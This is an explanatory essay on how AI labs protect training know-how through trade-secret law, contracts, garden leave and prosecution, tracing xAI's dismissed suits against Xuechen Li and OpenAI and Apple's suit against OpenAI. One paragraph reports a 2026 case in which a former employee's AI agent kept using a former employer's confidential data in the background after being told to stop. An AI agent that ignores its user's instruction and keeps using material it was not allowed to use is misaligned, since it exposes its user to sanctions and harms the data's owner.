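Ana copies the training code to a personal drive on her last evening. She may argue that she was entitled to see the code and never used it. *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), a California appeals decision, held that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation. The lab would reply that copying the code to a private drive broke her duty of confidence, so she acquired the copy by improper means. Even if that argument failed, the lab would probably win an emergency order because she also broke her contract. A judge could impose everything in the Li order and later award damages if she used the code.

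Ana's order should also cover any AI agent that has read the code. In July 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California considered a restraining order against a former employee of the marketing agency Capconvert. The order banned AI agents built or prompted with Capconvert's information. The former employee said he had told his agent to stop, but it kept using the data in the background. The judge treated this as his own violation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). The Li order, written less than a year earlier, doesn't mention agents.

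Ben copies nothing, but he remembers when each step comes and how large it is. The lab can claim those numbers as a secret, and a judge can forbid Ben to use or disclose them. If he has told a recruiter that he can cut the cost of a training run by 8%, the judge could also keep him off training schedules for some months. Without such evidence, *Whyte* protects him. Even if the lab succeeds, an injunction must describe what it forbids. The lab would have to file the numbers under seal and let only the competitor's outside lawyers read them, or the order would give away the secret.

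Carla remembers only that a smooth schedule failed on her former lab's largest models. When her new colleagues propose one, she tells them not to bother, and they skip a $3 million test. If the failure was a secret, she has disclosed it, and her former lab could in principle recover the $3 million. A judge could also order her not to describe the lab's results, but she could obey that order and still argue for a different schedule or vote against the smooth one. If she remembers no figures, she can also say that what she knows is the general skill and knowledge of an experienced engineer. Her former lab would probably never hear about the meeting, and I doubt many judges would punish her if it did.

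### Contracts, notice periods and noncompetes

A confidentiality agreement is the cheapest protection against someone like Ana. xAI's agreement required staff to return and delete the company's information when they left, and to let the company check their personal systems. Staff also agreed in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm, which a company normally has to show to get an injunction. But the contract binds only the employee, so xAI can't sue a new employer for breaching it, and courts don't ordinarily award punitive damages for breach of contract.

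California also limits how broad a confidentiality agreement can be. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an appeals court held that a trading firm's confidentiality terms were void because they covered almost anything usable in the securities business, which amounted to a lifetime noncompete. A lab would run the same risk if its agreement covered everything its engineers had learned about training models.

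Such agreements usually also assign the employee's inventions to the employer. If Ben devised the schedule at work, the lab owns it. Under section 2870 of California's Labor Code, the lab can't claim what he invents entirely on his own time with his own equipment, unless it relates to the lab's business or results from his work there. Most machine learning ideas relate to an AI lab's business, so the section gives an engineer there little protection until he leaves.

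Some employers put departing employees on *garden leave*, which keeps them on the payroll but not working. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) mentions another engineer who was on garden leave from xAI before joining OpenAI. During the leave, the engineer is still an employee and can't work for a rival. In California, however, most employees can resign at any time, so garden leave works only if the engineer would rather stay on paid leave than start the new job.

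The law is different in England, where courts enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some of its British staff under noncompetes of six months or a year, and paid them during that time. Google said it used noncompetes selectively.

A paid year away is the only one of these tools that works well against Ben and Carla. DeepMind doesn't have to prove that anyone took anything, and much of what the engineer remembers may be out of date by the end. But the lab pays a large salary for no work, and the engineer falls behind in a field that changes every few months. It may still be worth the money for a lab worried about a few people with detailed knowledge of its next model, but applying it to all technical staff would mostly idle engineers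 who would never have disclosed a secret.

### Prosecution

Criminal law gives the authorities powers that no employer has. They can search a home without warning, as the FBI did with Li's, and a conviction can lead to prison. Beck Reed Riden give three examples from other industries. Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole formulas for coatings, was sentenced to 14 years for offences that included economic espionage. Klaus Pflugbeil was sentenced to two years after pleading guilty to conspiring to send trade secrets that belonged to an electric vehicle company. Xiang Haitao pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit economic espionage in a scheme to take crop-yield software from a subsidiary of Monsanto.

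Detection was slower and less certain in the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking app on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year, starting in May 2022, and Google didn't notice. When Google asked about a later upload in December 2023, Ding signed a statement that he had deleted the material, much as Li later signed a certificate at xAI. Google discovered the earlier uploads only after learning that Ding had presented a Chinese start-up to investors as its chief executive.

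Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft and later raised the total to fourteen counts. Only the seven convictions for theft still stand. Nearly four years passed between the first upload and the verdict, so the prosecution could do little to keep Google's designs from being used in the meantime, though it may do more to deter other engineers.

Prosecutors would find it much harder to build a case against Ben or Carla, who left no files behind and may never have intended to harm anyone. However, spoken know-how can leave physical evidence if someone records it. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). They allege that the engineer aimed to capture confidential conversations about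 OpenAI's technology. A court has ordered the engineer to stay in custody (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*).

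## When the company that hires the engineer is liable

A lab that loses know-how to a rival that hired its engineer usually has good reason to sue both. The rival can pay much larger damages, and a court can order it to stop using the secret. But the engineer's confidentiality agreement doesn't bind the rival, so the lab needs a trade secret claim and must show wrongdoing for which the rival is responsible. On September 24, 2025, four weeks after suing Xuechen Li, xAI brought such a claim against OpenAI under the DTSA and state law.

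### From complaint to final dismissal

The suit concerned eight engineers and executives who left xAI in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI accused OpenAI of orchestrating the departures to obtain confidential information, including Grok's source code. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI (2025) said that it hires lawfully, had received no xAI secrets, and makes every new employee agree not to bring in a former employer's confidential information. It added that several of xAI's own founders had come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

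OpenAI asked Judge Rita Lin, who was also hearing the case against Li, to dismiss the suit. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they plausibly show that the defendant is liable, so Lin did not decide whether OpenAI had any of xAI's secrets. On January 30, 2026, she told both sides that she was inclined to grant the motion, and gave her reasons in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported that she dismissed the suit on February 24, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI".

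Lin gave xAI until March 17 to amend its complaint. She refused its request for six months to investigate first, and xAI then filed a version that focused on Li's recruitment. On June 15 she dismissed that too and did not let xAI try again, because she thought continuing would be "futile", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI had 30 days from the judgment to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Press reports of the ruling don't mention plans to appeal.

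### Acquisition or use by OpenAI itself

A company can be liable for a secret taken from a rival if it acquires, discloses or uses the secret itself, or induces someone else to do so. It can also be vicariously liable for what its employees do with the secret in their jobs.

For the first of these, xAI relied on a presentation that Li allegedly gave to OpenAI on July 13, 2025, while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI denies that the presentation took place. Lin assumed that it had and that Li had disclosed secrets in it. She still found the claim inadequate because xAI had alleged nothing to suggest that OpenAI knew the information was an xAI trade secret or that Li had acquired it improperly.

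An interviewer who hears a candidate describe a training method often can't tell whether it is a former employer's secret, a published technique or the candidate's own idea. But under the DTSA, a company can be liable if it had reason to know that it was improperly receiving a trade secret, even if it didn't actually know. If Li had shown a slide with the exact settings for Grok's latest training run, an experienced researcher at OpenAI would have had good reason to suspect the settings were confidential. xAI's original complaint didn't identify which secrets the presentation contained or who saw it.

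### Inducement

xAI's evidence of inducement came mostly from messages between Li and an OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. On July 24 the recruiter told Li that she was sending a link, which xAI believed led to a cloud storage location. xAI alleges that Li copied its files the next day. At around the time of one of his downloads, the recruiter also replied "nw!", probably short for "no worries", to a message whose content xAI didn't know.

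OpenAI says the link led to a recruiting portal with documents about pay and benefits, where Li couldn't upload anything. xAI itself alleged that he uploaded the code to his personal account. A recruiter might also send "nw!" to a candidate who apologised for answering late. Lin found that the messages did not support a plausible inference that OpenAI had encouraged theft. In February she added that it wasn't enough that several employees took information at around the same time, even though two of them had been in touch with the same recruiter over an encrypted app, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

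The March complaint put more weight on motive. xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted secrets behind Grok 4, released in July 2025, because OpenAI knew that its own forthcoming update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning. xAI also alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, a technique Li understood. But a lab that is behind in reinforcement learning also has a lawful reason to hire someone who is good at it.

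xAI also argued that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets by asking about his work. Lin rejected this because "merely asking" a candidate to discuss previous work is a routine part of hiring, in a passage quoted by MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026). Otherwise, employers would risk a lawsuit whenever they asked about a candidate's experience. Her reasoning protects an interviewer who asks an engineer to describe a difficult training problem they solved. It gives much less protection to one who asks for the settings that solved it.

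### Vicarious liability

Employers are often liable for what their employees do at work, even if they didn't know about it. Lin had explained how this applies to trade secrets in *Flexport v. Freightmate AI* (2025). Under that decision, if a future employee steals secrets for a company's benefit, the company is liable only if it later uses them or the employee uses them after starting work there. The employee's use must also be within the scope of the job and at least partly for the employer's benefit.

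An employer can be liable for an engineer's use of another company's trade secrets even if it forbade that use. OpenAI's agreement with new hires helps the company rebut a claim of inducement, but would not necessarily protect it if an engineer broke the agreement to speed up a project.

Lin considered each of the eight employees and found no plausible claim that any of them had used xAI's secrets in a job at OpenAI.

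| Former xAI employee | What xAI alleged | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Copied source code and gave OpenAI a presentation | He never worked at OpenAI |
| Jimmy Fraiture | Copied source code and a video before starting at OpenAI | Any sign that he used them there |
| A finance executive | Reacted with hostility when xAI asked for a certification as he left | Any sign that he later used secrets; people have many reasons to be hostile |
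| Two employees | Kept work chats and shared information from them with an unnamed third party | Any sign that the information was a trade secret, or that they shared it as part of their jobs at OpenAI |
| One employee | Tried to open an internal xAI document about data centres after joining OpenAI | The attempt failed |
| Two employees | Left for OpenAI | Any specific wrongdoing |

Fraiture's case was the most difficult. xAI alleged that he sent its source code to his personal device one day after accepting OpenAI's offer of a similar role, and about a month before he started there. It also alleged that he took a video of Elon Musk discussing confidential plans. OpenAI pointed out that, by xAI's account, he deleted the code while still on garden leave.

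Lin held that the copying alone did not make it plausible that Fraiture had used the material at OpenAI. If copying alone were enough, a company could face a lawsuit every time it unknowingly hired someone who had taken files from their last job. She called that "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession", and California courts do not treat mere possession as misappropriation.

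Someone who copies source code the day after accepting a rival's offer may well intend to use it there, so Lin's rule will sometimes end a suit over real misuse. But a company can't inspect a candidate's personal devices before hiring them. If copying by a new hire were enough for a suit to proceed, the new employer would have to pay for discovery and open its files to a competitor because of something it couldn't prevent. Labs would probably hire fewer people from their rivals, turning away many who had taken nothing.

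### Why the unfair competition claim failed

xAI also sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. The unlawful practice that xAI alleged was the taking of its secrets in violation of the DTSA, so CUTSA displaced that part of the claim, even though xAI hadn't sued under CUTSA.

xAI argued that OpenAI's poaching was also unfair because it harmed competition. But it had described the poaching only as a way to get its secrets, and it gave no other reason why hiring these people was anticompetitive. A lab might have a separate claim if a rival hired its whole training team just to keep them idle. Ordinary recruitment, even of eight people in one summer, is what California's ban on noncompetes is meant to allow.

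### Evidence in the rival's files

Lin's approach faces a serious objection. If a company encouraged an engineer to steal, the evidence is probably in its recruiters' messages and its interviewers' notes. The former employer usually can't demand those until discovery, and its case may never get that far unless it already has evidence of encouragement. The rule may therefore favour companies that hide their misconduct well. Sarah Tishler, a partner at Beck Reed Riden, says courts have so far declined to lower the standard to account for this.

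xAI asked for six months to strengthen its claims, and Lin answered that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Staff often move between AI labs. If a cluster of departures were enough to start discovery, most labs could demand to search their competitors' internal documents.

xAI also had other ways to investigate. In the case against Li, Lin had already let it seek evidence from third parties. OpenAI says that before the suit its lawyers repeatedly asked which information was missing, so that they could check whether OpenAI had it, and that xAI didn't respond. These methods would probably not uncover a spoken request to bring code, so some inducement will go unpunished. The alternative is to let companies search a rival's files on suspicion, which would be especially harmful in a field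 where those files are so valuable.

### Facts that might have been enough

In the earlier example, the engineer Ana copied her lab's training code before joining a competitor. Her case can help show which facts would have changed the result.

If the competitor's recruiter had written "bring the training code with you", Ana's old lab would have a strong claim of inducement, even if she never started the job. A signing bonus conditional on her handing over the code would be similarly damaging evidence. A large bonus with no such condition would prove little, because labs pay large sums to engineers who bring only their skills.

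Suppose instead that nobody asked Ana for the code, but in her second week she copies its two-step learning-rate schedule into the competitor's settings file. The competitor could be vicariously liable even if her manager didn't know about it and company policy forbade it. If she uses the schedule only for a private project at home, the competitor probably isn't liable, because she isn't doing her job or benefiting her employer.

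Her old lab could also write to the competitor, identify the schedule and explain how Ana took it. If the competitor then trains another model with the schedule, it can no longer say it had no reason to know that she took it. The letter has to be specific, so the lab would want the competitor's lawyers to agree to keep it confidential. It might stop the competitor's use of the schedule without a lawsuit, and it would make any later lawsuit much stronger.

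### Proving use inside a model

If xAI's suit had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. Tishler calls the difficulty of proving this the black box problem. A company whose salesperson takes a customer list may soon notice a competitor calling its customers, but when an engineer takes training code, outsiders see only that the competitor's models are improving, as every lab's are. Tishler adds that even the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic admit they don't fully understand how their models work, which makes it hard to trace a capability to a stolen file.

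Training know-how is easier to trace, because the settings file for a training run contains the learning-rate schedule, and the developer's code repository will usually show who added it and when. The main difficulty is getting these records, which normally requires discovery. Even with the records, memorised know-how is harder to trace. If Ben, who copied no files, tries several schedules at his new job and settles on the one he remembers, the records will look much like independent research.

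Courts have accepted indirect evidence of use. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), the self-driving car company WeRide alleged that former executives had copied its source code and founded a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving capabilities. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put theirs elsewhere. The expert testified that WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. The court granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until trial.

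In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), Autodesk alleged that ZWCAD's design software had the same oddities and bugs as its own, and that these could only have come from wholesale copying of Autodesk's code. The court let the trade secret claims proceed.

Fast development and copied bugs are both harder to use as evidence in AI. DeepSeek's quick release of a reasoning model shows how fast labs can catch up, so speed alone proves little. AI agents that write code also make short development times less suspicious. Copied bugs are difficult to spot because customers who use a model through a website can't see its code. The bugs would be easier to find if the rival published its model along with the software that splits text into pieces. xAI listed its own methods for splitting text among its secrets, and a rival's version with the same peculiar errors would be good evidence of copying. Tishler also suggests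 checking a rival's patent applications, but these will reveal little if labs prefer to keep their training methods secret.

### How stopping Li weakened the case against OpenAI

Tishler points out that xAI's early victory over Li made its case against OpenAI harder. The restraining order xAI won kept him from starting at OpenAI, so xAI couldn't argue that he had used its code in the job.

The order against Li was probably still worth seeking. If it kept xAI's code out of OpenAI, xAI lost a claim for damages only because the order had prevented the harm. A lab that lets an engineer start work so that it can build a better case may lose its secret for good, and a judge may later ask why it waited if the threat was so serious. OpenAI made a similar criticism of xAI for not seeking an emergency order against OpenAI itself.

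### Apple's suit and OpenAI's countersuit

On July 10, 2026, less than a month after Lin's final ruling, Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets about consumer devices rather than AI models. The other defendants are OpenAI's hardware subsidiary, io Products, and two former Apple employees: Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an engineer. Apple alleges a coordinated scheme, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. In August, Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI and the two men deny the allegations.

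Apple alleges the kinds of facts that were missing from xAI's case. It says its former employees used its confidential information in interviews to learn more from other Apple staff, and taught new hires how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple. If so, they did this while working for OpenAI. One of the accused is a senior executive. Apple's forensic expert also concluded that Liu used a file containing an Apple trade secret in March 2026, two months after he joined OpenAI. *Flexport* requires this kind of evidence for vicarious liability. The defendants' expert reported no evidence that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform.

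The case is before Judge Edward Davila, who also decided *WeRide* and *Autodesk*. On October 13 he ordered OpenAI to hand over some evidence early, including the guides and scripts it used to interview Apple candidates for its hardware group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). xAI never reached that stage. Davila did, however, refuse to give Apple early access to all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He called OpenAI's complaint that Apple wanted to "rummage" through its files "not entirely frivolous", though he noted that Apple had already provided a preliminary list of its secrets.

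The next day Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple a preliminary injunction, and OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, according to Mendes's *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (2026). On October 16 he approved a written agreement that also requires the defendants to submit copies of devices and accounts containing Apple information for Apple's expert to inspect. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) notes that this did not decide whether anyone took a trade secret. Apple has since said that OpenAI has "been ordered to stop using" its confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). That wording suggests a finding of past use, which Davila hasn't made. The trial is due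 to start on July 19, 2027.

On November 27 OpenAI countersued, alleging that Apple obtained OpenAI's plans for future devices by rehiring a former employee who had spent six months at OpenAI. It also accuses Apple of encouraging staff to work on personal devices and accounts, then making it hard to separate work and personal material when they leave. OpenAI argues that this lets Apple accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the two men also say Apple's suit depends on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left. If they are right, the monitoring would help explain how Apple, before discovery, had evidence that xAI lacked.

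In its case against Apple, OpenAI now has to meet the standard it held xAI to. OpenAI says the employee Apple rehired sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, and it infers from the timing that he may have joined OpenAI to steal them. Apple denies using him to get OpenAI's information, and said in October that its own investigation had found none. xAI also relied on suspicious timing and copied files. Under Lin's reasoning, OpenAI will need facts showing that Apple encouraged the copying, knowingly received the files or benefited from their use, although Davila doesn't have to follow her rulings.
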